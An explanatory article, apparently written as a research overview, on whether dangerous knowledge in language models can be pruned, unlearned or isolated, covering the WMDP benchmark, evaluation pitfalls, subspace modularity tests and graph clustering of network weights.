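# Testing whether dangerous capabilities are localized enough to remove or isolate

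## What it takes to remove a dangerous capability from a network

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. This training also gives it knowledge that its developer may not want to offer to every user. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. For example, the virology that helps one person design a vaccine could help another design a pathogen. Developers mostly handle this problem by controlling the model's outputs. A smaller body of research targets the knowledge itself and tests whether a developer can cut out, overwrite or switch off the part of the network that carries a hazardous capability while the rest keeps working.

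The plan to remove a dangerous capability from a network assumes that the capability is localized, meaning that a small, identifiable part of the network carries it, so that removing the part removes the capability and little else. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. It adjusts billions of numbers together to reduce prediction error, and no step assigns virology to one place and cooking to another.

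### Where a transformer keeps what it learns

Almost all current language models are transformers. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are mostly weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations are numbers the network computes anew for each input. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters and is visible only in its activations.

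A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that all the layers share. Each component computes a result from the stream's current contents and adds it to the stream, so information persists through the stack unless a later component cancels it.

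Every block has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: if "mud" and "fish" occur earlier in a sentence, heads can copy what is needed to mark "bank" as a riverbank. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It has a hidden layer, typically with four times as many coordinates as the stream, and each of those coordinates is a neuron. Neuron *i* computes an activation *aᵢ* from the stream and contributes a fixed vector *vᵢ*, scaled by that activation, so that (leaving aside a constant) the output of the block is a sum:

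a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Switching off a neuron sets its activation to zero and removes its term from the sum. The feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the beginner's guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Researchers also credit these blocks with much of the recall of stored facts, so they are the natural first place to look for hazardous knowledge. Some models replace the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An expert could be removed separately, but ordinary training does not require any expert to specialize in one subject.

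Neurons are also poor units of meaning. On the prevailing account, a feature such as "this text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge" corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, and a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting these directions overlap. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this idea, called superposition, as a working hypothesis and notes that one neuron may help represent dozens or hundreds of features. If so, deleting a neuron to remove one feature does some harm to all the others it helps represent. It might then be better to remove a subspace, a set of directions running across many neurons.

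### Pruning, unlearning and isolation

The usual safeguards leave this machinery in place. Refusal training shows the model examples of declining harmful requests, and output filters are separate classifiers that screen what the model produces. The AI company Anthropic uses both, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that neither changes the knowledge stored in the underlying model, so a determined attacker may still get at it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts removal, which is meant to work no matter who asks, with refusal training, which relies on the model to judge how legitimate a request is from text that the requester wrote.

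Researchers try to remove dangerous capabilities in three ways. Pruning permanently deletes chosen neurons, heads or weights from a trained model. Unlearning changes a trained model, usually through further training, so that it loses specified knowledge, and these changes may occur anywhere in the network. Isolation starts during training, which the developer arranges so that the capability collects in designated parts of the network. The developer can later delete those parts for most users and keep them for vetted ones. One isolation method, selective gradient masking, lets data labeled as hazardous update only the designated parameters.

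*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early unlearning method called CUT, which trains the model further to minimize a two-part loss, L = L_forget + α · L_retain. The forget term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text along a direction found by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" some topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. The retain term penalizes any drift from the original model's activations on harmless text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In practice CUT updates weights in only three adjacent layers, but it does not require anyone to have found where the network stores its knowledge of virology.

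### Deciding what counts as removed

The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives a strict definition in which both are parts of the training data: if D is everything the model trained on and D_f is the forget set, the retain set is D with D_f removed. Exact unlearning means running the same training again on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning means getting close to that retrained model without doing the retraining.

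Removing a capability is a less precisely defined task, because nobody can list every document that taught a model virology. *Position* (2026) argues that the term "machine unlearning" is overused and, for this reason, should be reserved for cases with a precisely specified forget set. It cautions that many benchmarks reward a model for not disclosing something on the test prompts, which a model can do while retaining the knowledge. Safety researchers still use the term more broadly, but this concern about evidence is valid under either definition.

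Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the knowledge to be kept is every fact outside the target, far more than any retain set can list, and that the retain set in effect determines where forgetting stops. For CUT, for example, Li and colleagues collected retain sets specific to biology and computing, but found that the method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because material close to the forget set tended to teach the unlearned knowledge back. That text did not single out introductory virology as knowledge to keep, and the model lost it.

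Most studies measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of four-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions; *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives the present count as 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. To avoid giving weapons instructions, the questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge, such as how to reconstruct viruses from genetic sequences. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and found that two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Their unlearning method, CUT, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where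 guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by only 1.5 points.

A score near 25% is weaker evidence than it looks, and a score well above it does not prove much either. A model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan, or it may score well without knowing them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so it used a subset of 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer choices alone.

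The cybersecurity questions barely match the forget documents. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes a rival unlearning method, checked whether any keyword from the correct answer appears anywhere in those documents. One does for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. Of five cybersecurity matches examined by hand, four were coincidences, such as "address" in a question about memory layout matching a passage on network hardware. The paper estimates that the documents teach 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five cases are too few to support that estimate well (one in five of 46% is nearer 9%), and the researchers had a reason to look for a mismatch, since their own method lowers the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points. But even without the estimate, more than half of the cybersecurity questions have no keyword match. If the forget documents never taught most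 of the answers, a method that lowers the score to chance must be disrupting something broader than what those documents contain.

A better baseline is a filtered model, trained in the same way but without the hazardous data, because it shows how a model behaves when it never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of these models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, about 8% of the main training corpus. Filtering did not measurably reduce general abilities. On the multiple-choice biology questions, however, the filtered models scored higher than unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Some of the gap may come from documents the filter missed,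 but it is still evidence against treating the lowest score as the most thorough removal. When a model scores lower than one that never saw the material, the removal method is probably interfering with its answers, and such interference can leave the knowledge in place.

Reference models have an obvious drawback, which is the price of a second training run. That confines them mostly to small models.

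### Six claims between a cluster and a safe removal

Suppose that a researcher finds a cluster of neurons in a trained network and proposes to delete it to make the model safer. The proposal rests on six separate claims:

1. The network has groups of tightly connected parts.
2. A group serves a particular capability.
3. The capability needs that group.
4. No other part also carries the capability.
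5. The group does little else.
6. The capability does not come back.

Evidence for one condition is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. For example, a network could meet the first condition by having tightly connected groups, but fail the second because those groups don't correspond to subjects. The groups might instead divide the work by kind of text, with one for source code, another for dialogue and another for formal prose. They would be real groups, but knowledge of virology would be spread across several of them.

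A group of neurons may become active whenever the input concerns viruses but only shift the answer toward technical vocabulary, while neurons elsewhere supply the facts. Switching the group off would then make the answers plainer but leave them correct, because the capability doesn't depend on that group.

A capability is harder to remove when the network stores it twice. If the two copies are interchangeable, switching off either one changes nothing, so neither passes the test of whether the capability needs it. The greater danger is a second copy that the test does not reach. For example, a model might learn a laboratory protocol from English papers and again, in different neurons, from Chinese ones. Deleting the first group of neurons would wipe out its score on an English test. The researcher would conclude that the capability needed that group, which is true of the capability as tested,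 but a user who asked in Chinese would still get the protocol.

Even if a network stores a dangerous capability in only one place, the neurons there may also store something valuable. Suppose the only group of neurons that carries knowledge of how a virus becomes more transmissible also carries basic immunology. Deleting that group would remove both. CUT caused similar damage without deleting anything, since it impaired knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) adds that a dangerous capability can emerge from combining pieces of knowledge that are each benign, in which case it has no store of its own to delete.

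Finally, a clean removal may not last. A model that has lost one narrow topic but kept the surrounding biology may need only a few papers to relearn that topic. The last two claims are therefore in tension, because the more neighboring knowledge a removal spares, the less training the model is likely to need to relearn what was removed. The filtered reference model is useful here because it shows how fast a model learns the topic when it has no hidden remnant of it. A model can also regain the capability without further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

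The three interventions do not lean on the same claims.

| Claim | Pruning | Unlearning | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Groups exist | Only if clustering selects the parts | Not needed | Training creates the group |
| 2. A group serves the capability | Only if clustering selects the parts | Not needed | Training assigns the capability to it |
| 3. The capability needs the group | Needed | Only for methods that edit located parts | Needed; deleting the group tests it |
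| 4. No other part carries it | Needed | Needed: no usable trace anywhere | Needed: no leakage into general parameters |
| 5. The group does little else | Needed | Needed of whatever the update changes | Needed |
| 6. The capability does not come back | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Pruning can remove a capability even if the neurons behind it are scattered, as long as there are few of them and someone can find them. Who can retrain the model also matters. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it freely, while a user who reaches it only through a company's interface can train it only as much as the company allows.

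### Google DeepMind's account of what is contested

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind discuss these methods as "capability suppression". They set a demanding standard for complete removal: restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. They say it is contested whether any published unlearning method removes knowledge from a model's weights, and cite work suggesting that the knowledge survives. They also cite doubts that the methods work as well as their inventors report. They conclude that full removal has been technically elusive so far and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

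These methods can still reduce risk by making a capability harder to restore, even when the knowledge remains, particularly for models whose weights stay with the company. Official assessments are similar but more positive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that unlearning can make models substantially safer while somewhat impairing legitimate uses, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists more robust removal as a research priority. The more positive wording describes suppressing a capability in ordinary use, which a method can do while falling well short of the standard that Shah and colleagues set.

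In April 2025 they thought it unclear whether confining a capability to one part of a network would significantly reduce the model's general abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) has since reported an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module worked as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, reports that the removal caused no loss of general performance. It also says that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

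## Defining the capability and the parts to be tested

How entangled a capability looks depends partly on how a researcher defines it and which parts of the model they test. "Virology" can mean a list of facts, skill at designing experiments, or success at growing a virus. The part to switch off can be a single weight or a whole layer. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find some part that seems to carry some version of the capability.

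### Facts, skills and whole tasks

Even facts, the easiest capability to specify, need to be defined carefully. Peleg and colleagues built each forget topic, such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster, from 25 separate facts. They asked about each fact directly, in reverse (giving the answer and asking for the topic) and indirectly, without naming the topic. One method they tested, RMU (the successor to CUT), pushes activations on the forget text in a random direction. After RMU with a forget set of direct questions alone, a 3-billion-parameter model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked directly. Adding indirect questions to the test raised that share to 80%, and reverse questions retrieved every fact. Defining the capability as answering direct questions would therefore have led to a report of near-complete removal.

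A model can also lose the ability to recall a fact but still recognize it. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tried a training loss that lowers the score of the correct next token. The model stopped producing the hazardous answers but could still pick them out of a multiple-choice list. Sondej and Yang consider recognition much less harmful than recall, but WMDP measures recognition.

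A skill is harder to define because no list of statements covers all of it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Python programming as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill and measured it by how well the model predicts code. They first removed the comments because otherwise the forget set would have contained a good deal of English.

Success at a whole task is closest to what developers worry about. Li and colleagues describe the route to a bioweapon as an idea followed by a loop of designing, building, testing and learning. WMDP tests knowledge useful at those stages, but not whether a model can complete the loop. A whole-task test would measure that, but its failures are hard to interpret. A model may fail because the intervention removed its knowledge of virology or because it damaged the model's ability to plan twenty steps ahead. To detect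 damage to planning, the retain set needs harmless tasks of similar length.

How much knowledge to include in the forget set is a separate decision. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three grades of hazard: general biology is the lowest, expert-level virology is the middle, and a "cookbook for smallpox" is the highest. They try to remove the middle grade, which gives access to the highest, while keeping as much of the lowest as possible. For chemistry, they measured hazardous knowledge but did not attempt unlearning, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

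A narrow forget set spares more of what the model should keep, but it may be harder to remove. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which single facts were harder to unlearn when the training text mixed them with facts to be kept.

Text about a dangerous strain often explains ordinary immunology in the same paragraph. Widening the forget set to whole passages makes the dangerous knowledge easier to remove, but it also removes the immunology.

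Some questions are hard to classify as dangerous or harmless. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give an example in *BLUR*: whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The treatment is benign, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can be used as a weapon. Unless researchers decide beforehand how to classify such questions, they can later count either answer as a success.

### Neighboring abilities and easy retain sets

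Unlearning methods train on one retain set to preserve the model's other abilities, and researchers use another to measure the damage. The best text for training may not be the best for scoring. CUT worked best when trained with general Wikipedia text, while *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) settled on an even mix of Wikipedia text and questions from the hazardous subject's retain documents. The scoring set, though, must include subjects closely related to the hazardous one, such as general biology, immunology and vaccine design for virology, or ordinary programming, debugging and network defense for cyberattack.

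General web text is too easy a test because it covers little of the knowledge entangled with the capability. Suppose a lesion halves a model's accuracy on immunology, which makes up 1% of the retain questions. If the model was equally good at every subject, its average accuracy falls by only 0.5%, for example from 80% to 79.6%, so the capability looks cleanly separable despite the damage to immunology.

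In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), removing hazardous biology with RMU lowered accuracy by about 1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and by about 3% on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. Accuracy fell by 51% on harmless questions close to the forget set. A retain set of textbook-level biology questions can therefore be too easy to reveal this damage.

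Peleg and colleagues found the same pattern with the Challenger disaster. Before unlearning, their model scored 86% on general-knowledge questions and 44% on questions about the nearest harmless facts, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. After unlearning, it scored between 84% and 88% on general knowledge with five of the six methods, but no method left it above 16% on the nearest facts. After RMU, the model was also sensitive to the capitalized word "Challenger" wherever it appeared, but not to lowercase "challenger".

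Some of this damage isn't evidence of entanglement, because the training data in that comparison left out the nearest facts. When Peleg and colleagues trained with a retain set that marked the boundary more finely, one simple method's average retain score rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the untouched model. A test can underestimate how separable a capability is if the boundary is badly drawn, or overestimate it if the retain set is easy.

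The problem also occurs in image classifiers. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) removed the class "aquarium fish" from a classifier and measured accuracy on the four other kinds of fish separately from accuracy on 95 less related classes. Several methods that removed the target class well reduced accuracy mainly on the other fish.

Some careful studies still don't measure damage to capabilities closely related to the one being removed. In their biology experiments, Sondej and colleagues allowed MUDMAN to lower accuracy by at most one point on a version of MMLU that excluded all questions about biology and health. Excluding those questions avoids counting intended losses as damage, but it also omits the subjects where collateral damage is most likely.

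How entangled a capability is with related ones also depends on the network. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used selective gradient masking from none to all. More masking left biology less entangled with other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to retained subjects in the least entangled models as in the model trained without masking. With the third method, the advantage was 1.3-fold and within the error bars. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may have changed the models in other ways.

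Wybitul and colleagues scored medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are related to biology, separately from the remaining subjects. Performance fell more in these three fields, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

### From single weights to whole layers

The parts available for testing vary widely in size and number. Each of those 254-million-parameter models has 16 layers, 512 attention heads and 65,536 neurons. A layer is too coarse for most purposes, since text on every subject passes through it. Heads and experts are easy to remove, but each may do several jobs. Single weights allow the finest cuts, and there are millions of them. Subspaces are hard to choose because a layer's activations contain infinitely many directions, with no labels showing what each one represents.

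A network of two neurons shows why the choice matters. Let the activations be n₁ and n₂, and suppose that two functions read them as follows:

A = (n₁ + n₂)/√2

B = (n₁ − n₂)/√2

If n₁ = 3 and n₂ = 1, then A receives 2.83 and B receives 1.41. Deleting the first neuron sets n₁ to zero, so A receives 0.71 and B receives −0.71. Deleting the second neuron instead gives both functions 2.12. Each deletion changes the inputs to both functions, so a researcher who tested only neurons would conclude that A and B are inseparable.

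Now delete the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 instead. This means subtracting from the activations whatever lies along u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The component along u is 2.83, which is the input A receives. Subtracting this component turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), so A now receives zero while B still receives 1.41. The two functions were already separate, but they used directions diagonal to the neuron axes.

Rotation is not always enough. Suppose that A still reads (n₁ + n₂)/√2 but B reads n₁ alone. The two directions are now 45 degrees apart, and subtracting everything along u harms B by changing n₁ from 3 to 1. A slanted cut avoids this by keeping n₁ at 3 and setting n₂ to −3, so that A receives zero and B still receives 3. But no such cut can separate the two functions if they read the same direction.

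### The three levels of Saha, Bergen and Khosla

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, built a test around these distinctions. They look for a matrix Q that rewrites a layer's activations h as three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The first block should serve function A, the second function B, and the third should hold everything else. At the unit level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each block consists of whole neurons. At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the activations, which separates the two functions in the first two-neuron example. At the linear level, Q may be any invertible matrix whose stretching stays within a limit, which allows the slanted cut in the second example. The levels are nested, so a split that exists at one level also exists at every looser one.

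Their main experiments use recurrent networks, which update a set of hidden units step by step. They train Q together with two simple readouts, one that must perform task A from z_A alone and one that must perform task B from z_B alone. This training favors blocks that contain enough information for their tasks, but it does not establish that the network uses those blocks. So they then run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every step, convert the result back with the inverse of Q, and measure accuracy on both tasks.

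They summarize the outcome in a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B))

S_A is the drop in accuracy on task A from removing A's own block, and C_A is the drop on A from removing B's block. S_B and C_B are the corresponding drops for task B. The index is the smaller intended effect (S_A or S_B) minus the larger side effect (C_A or C_B).

One set of networks judged either the motion or the color of a noisy stimulus, with 87.2% accuracy on each task. Removing the motion block lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and color accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the color block lowered color accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. Subtracting the larger side effect (0.036) from the smaller intended drop (0.314) gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing gets half of these trials right, so the practical maximum is about 0.37 rather than 1.

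The main result comes from networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. The two tasks chosen share no computation. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues compared two activation functions, the formulas that turn a unit's input into its activation. Earlier work had found specialized units in networks with softplus but not in those with tanh, which levels off at both ends.

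| Level | DDI, softplus networks | DDI, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing whole units revealed no separation, and a trained search for a better grouping of units found a separation of only 0.08. But rotating the activations revealed a clear double dissociation. Failing to find specialized neurons is therefore weak evidence that a capability cannot be removed.

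The softplus figures show that the search does not always find the best split. Every orthogonal map is also allowed at the linear level, so the best linear score cannot be lower than the best orthogonal one, yet the search returned 0.70 for linear maps and 0.73 for orthogonal maps. A low score may therefore mean only that the search missed a better split. The 0.47 is the highest score across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits that the researchers tried.

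The more serious limit is that the results are much weaker for tasks that overlap. Saha and colleagues also paired a task that compares two stimuli with a version that adds a delay, and with one that adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to. For these pairs, even at the linear level and with the most favorable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. Hazardous virology and general biology resemble these pairs more than they resemble two unrelated tasks, so the results are much less encouraging for separating virology from vaccine design than for separating it from an unrelated skill such as writing poetry.

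The size of the subspace matters too. In the motion and color networks, single directions predicted each stimulus well, but deleting them changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so a direction can predict a subject without the network depending on it. The separation appeared only with blocks of about 15 directions.

The evidence for language models comes from a retrieval test. Saha and colleagues trained Q on sentence pairs that share either meaning or grammatical form, then checked which sentences lay closest together in each block. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reordering the neurons barely separated grammar from meaning, while rotations and general linear maps separated them strongly. This shows how the model arranges information, but the researchers did not test whether removing a block makes the model lose its grammar. They name such behavioral tests as the next step.

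A more flexible search also needs a stricter control. A rotation of 256 units has 32,640 adjustable numbers and a general matrix has 65,536, so a search may find an apparent split by fitting chance patterns in the data. Chosen neurons can reasonably be compared with random ones, but a learned subspace needs a null model fitted by the same search. Saha and colleagues did this for the motion and color networks by refitting Q after shuffling the correct answers. The average index fell from 0.261 to 0.010, which is good evidence that flexibility alone did not produce the split.

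### When finer parts are better

If neurons are too coarse a target, single weights might work better. Sondej and colleagues compared the two while developing MUDMAN, using a model of only 14 million parameters, with Python as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They first switched off the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on the Wikipedia text. Then they scored each weight by multiplying the activations on either side of it, and switched off weights based on those scores. They report that targeting weights was "dramatically better" but give no figures. Both approaches did worse than methods that choose their targets using gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights. The comparison supports the view that a neuron mixes several functions, but it is weak evidence about virology in a large model, because the model tested was tiny and the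 retain set was easy.

Finer parts are not always better, either. In their later work on CIR, Sondej and Yang found that the weight changes that make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. They used a third fact, about Rome, to predict which changes would do such damage, and blocked them. Blocking individual weights left the damage at 33% of the intended effect. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced it to 5%, and removing shared directions worked better still. The damage followed rows and columns because each weight change is the product of an incoming activation and an outgoing gradient.

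*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that, in an 8-billion-parameter model, the 50 most prominent directions for hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation in activations on harmless biology text. These directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and even "the". The less prominent directions responded to specialized material, such as a particular technique of reverse genetics. A part is useful to test if it separates general directions from specialized ones, whatever its size.

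### What to write down in advance

The pass mark should be set early because it can determine the result on its own. When Sondej and Yang stopped training as soon as loss on general text had risen by 0.1%, two rival methods lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by at most one percentage point. For the main comparison, they gave those methods a limit of 3%. RepSelect does better by applying one damage limit to every method, although it too measures the damage on Wikipedia text. Forgetting also needs a limit. Wybitul and colleagues stopped once a model predicted biology text slightly worse than a filtered reference model did.

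Before the first measurement, a researcher should record:

1. The capability, as facts, a skill or a whole task, and every form of question that counts as showing it.
2. The forget set, with a ruling on borderline cases such as the Botox question.
3. The neighboring abilities, each with its own score. The lesion studies of 2026 set these out in a damage matrix.
4. The kind of part, how many parts or directions to remove, and how to switch them off.
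5. The search that will choose the parts, the data it may use, and a control that repeats the same search.
6. The pass mark. For example: virology accuracy within two points of a filtered reference model, no neighboring ability down by more than three points, and a better result than 95 of 100 controls.

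## Clustering a network and how clustering algorithms mislead

One way to search for removable parts is to look only at how a model's parts connect, ignoring what the model has learned. The researcher represents the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, and runs an algorithm that divides the nodes into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. These algorithms come from the study of social and biological networks. *Community detection in graphs* (Fortunato, 2009) describes a standard test case, a karate club of 34 members that split in two after its president and its instructor fell out. An algorithm has to recover the two camps from a record of which members met outside the club, and many algorithms misplace the members who stood between the camps. Researchers can check the results against the club's actual split, but they have no known correct grouping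 for a neural network, so an algorithm can fail there without anyone noticing.

### From weights to a graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied the simplest method to image classifiers. Each neuron is a node, and neurons in adjacent layers are joined by links whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is instead a channel, the output of one filter. The method ignores biases (the constants added to each neuron's input) and needs no data.

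Taking absolute values discards the signs. Suppose two neurons feed into a third, one with weight +2 and the other with weight −2. The graph records two equally strong links, although their effects cancel whenever the two neurons are equally active. The graph is also the same for every input, so a large weight from a neuron that almost never activates counts in full.

A second method starts from the neurons' activity. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) links units by similarity, and the simplest measure is the correlation between two neurons' activations over many inputs. But two neurons can be correlated without influencing each other if both respond to the same earlier neuron. The graph also depends on the inputs, so no virology group can appear if they include no virology.

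In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) based their links on influence instead. They ran ten million prompts through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared in the lists for the same prompt more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

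Transformers raise a further difficulty because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, the residual stream lets any component influence any later one. Links between adjacent layers cover every direct connection in a simple layered classifier, but they cover only 11 of the 66 pairs of layers in a 12-layer transformer.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, includes the long-range links. If W is the matrix through which one component writes to the stream and R is the matrix through which a later one reads from it, the strength of the link is

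C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the vector that the first writes and the vector that the second reads. Wang applied this to the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model and kept 1,051 unusually strong links out of 28,512 candidates. The median link spanned five layers, and each of the five groups that a clustering algorithm found spanned at least eight of the model's 12 layers. A graph of adjacent layers would have missed most of this structure. Wang's graph shows which connections the weights permit, though, and not which ones the model uses on a given input.

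### The same function, a different graph

Another defect of raw weights is that they can differ between networks that compute the same function. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling a ReLU neuron's input doubles its output. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) states the general rule for any positive factor.

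Rescaling a neuron's weights does change the graph. Suppose neuron *h* receives a weight of 1 from neuron *a* and sends a weight of 1 to neuron *b*. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one gives 2 and 0.5, so *h* seems to belong with *a*. Doing the reverse gives 0.5 and 2, so *h* seems to belong with *b*. All three networks give identical outputs for every input, but a clustering algorithm may put *h* in different groups, and a researcher deleting one of those groups would then delete different neurons depending on the scaling.

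When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be easier to cluster, training could improve the score just by rescaling neurons. They prevented this by resetting the scale after every update, so that each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias had a combined length of √2. In a network that is already trained, a researcher can rescale the neurons at random, cluster again and distrust any group that changes. A group that stays the same could still be an artifact of something other than scale.

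Some methods avoid the problem. Wang's formula divides by the size of both matrices, and correlations do not depend on scale. In the score that Shilov and colleagues used, doubling a neuron's activation halves its gradient, so their product stays the same. The problem matters for current models even though few of them use ReLU. The feed-forward blocks of Llama models multiply two signals to produce each neuron's activation, and one of those signals allows the same rescaling.

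### Two scores and two algorithms

The most common score for a division is the modularity score Q (unrelated to the matrix that Saha and colleagues call Q):

Q = Σ [ eₛ/m − (dₛ/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. The graph has m links, eₛ of them inside group s, and dₛ is the sum of the degrees (link counts) of the group's nodes. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected there under Q's null model, which rewires the graph at random but keeps every node's degree. In a weighted graph, link strengths replace the counts. Putting the whole graph into one group gives Q = 0.

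The normalized cut, or n-cut, needs no null model:

n-cut = Σ (weight of links leaving group s) / dₛ

For example, two triangles joined by a single link form a graph with seven links. Each triangle has three internal links and a total degree of 7. Treating the triangles as two groups gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36 and n-cut = 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29.

Dividing n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that leads out of it. With 12 groups, Filan and colleagues measured n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 in untrained networks, so on average about 86% of a group's weight led outside the group. One set of trained and pruned digit classifiers had an average n-cut of 8.35, which puts the share at 70%. Those networks were more clusterable than untrained ones, but their groups were still far from self-contained.

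Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is not feasible in a large graph, so researchers use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Choose the number of groups, k. Put the link weights in a matrix A and the nodes' degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix, and find its k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector holds one number per node.
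3. Use each node's k numbers as its coordinates.
4. Group nearby points with k-means: place k centers, assign each node to the nearest one, move each center to the average of its nodes, and repeat until nothing changes.

If the graph consisted of k separate pieces, all the nodes in a piece would have the same coordinates. Weak links between the pieces make those coordinates differ only slightly.

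The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, k. Filan and colleagues used 12, and when they repeated some tests with other values, only k = 2 led to different conclusions. A low n-cut can also be misleading, because some of their networks had an n-cut near zero when a few tiny groups of neurons had become almost disconnected but the bulk of the network remained undivided. Listing the group sizes shows when this has happened.

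The Louvain algorithm, which Vincent Blondel and colleagues introduced in 2008, searches for a high Q and chooses the number of groups itself:

1. Start with every node in its own group.
2. Visit the nodes in random order. Move each one into whichever neighboring group raises Q the most, or leave it where it is if no move raises Q.
3. Keep going until no single move helps.
4. Turn each group into one node, add up the links between groups, and return to step 2 with the smaller graph. Stop when Q no longer rises.

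Merging groups i and j, with eᵢⱼ links between them, changes Q by

ΔQ = eᵢⱼ/m − dᵢdⱼ/2m²

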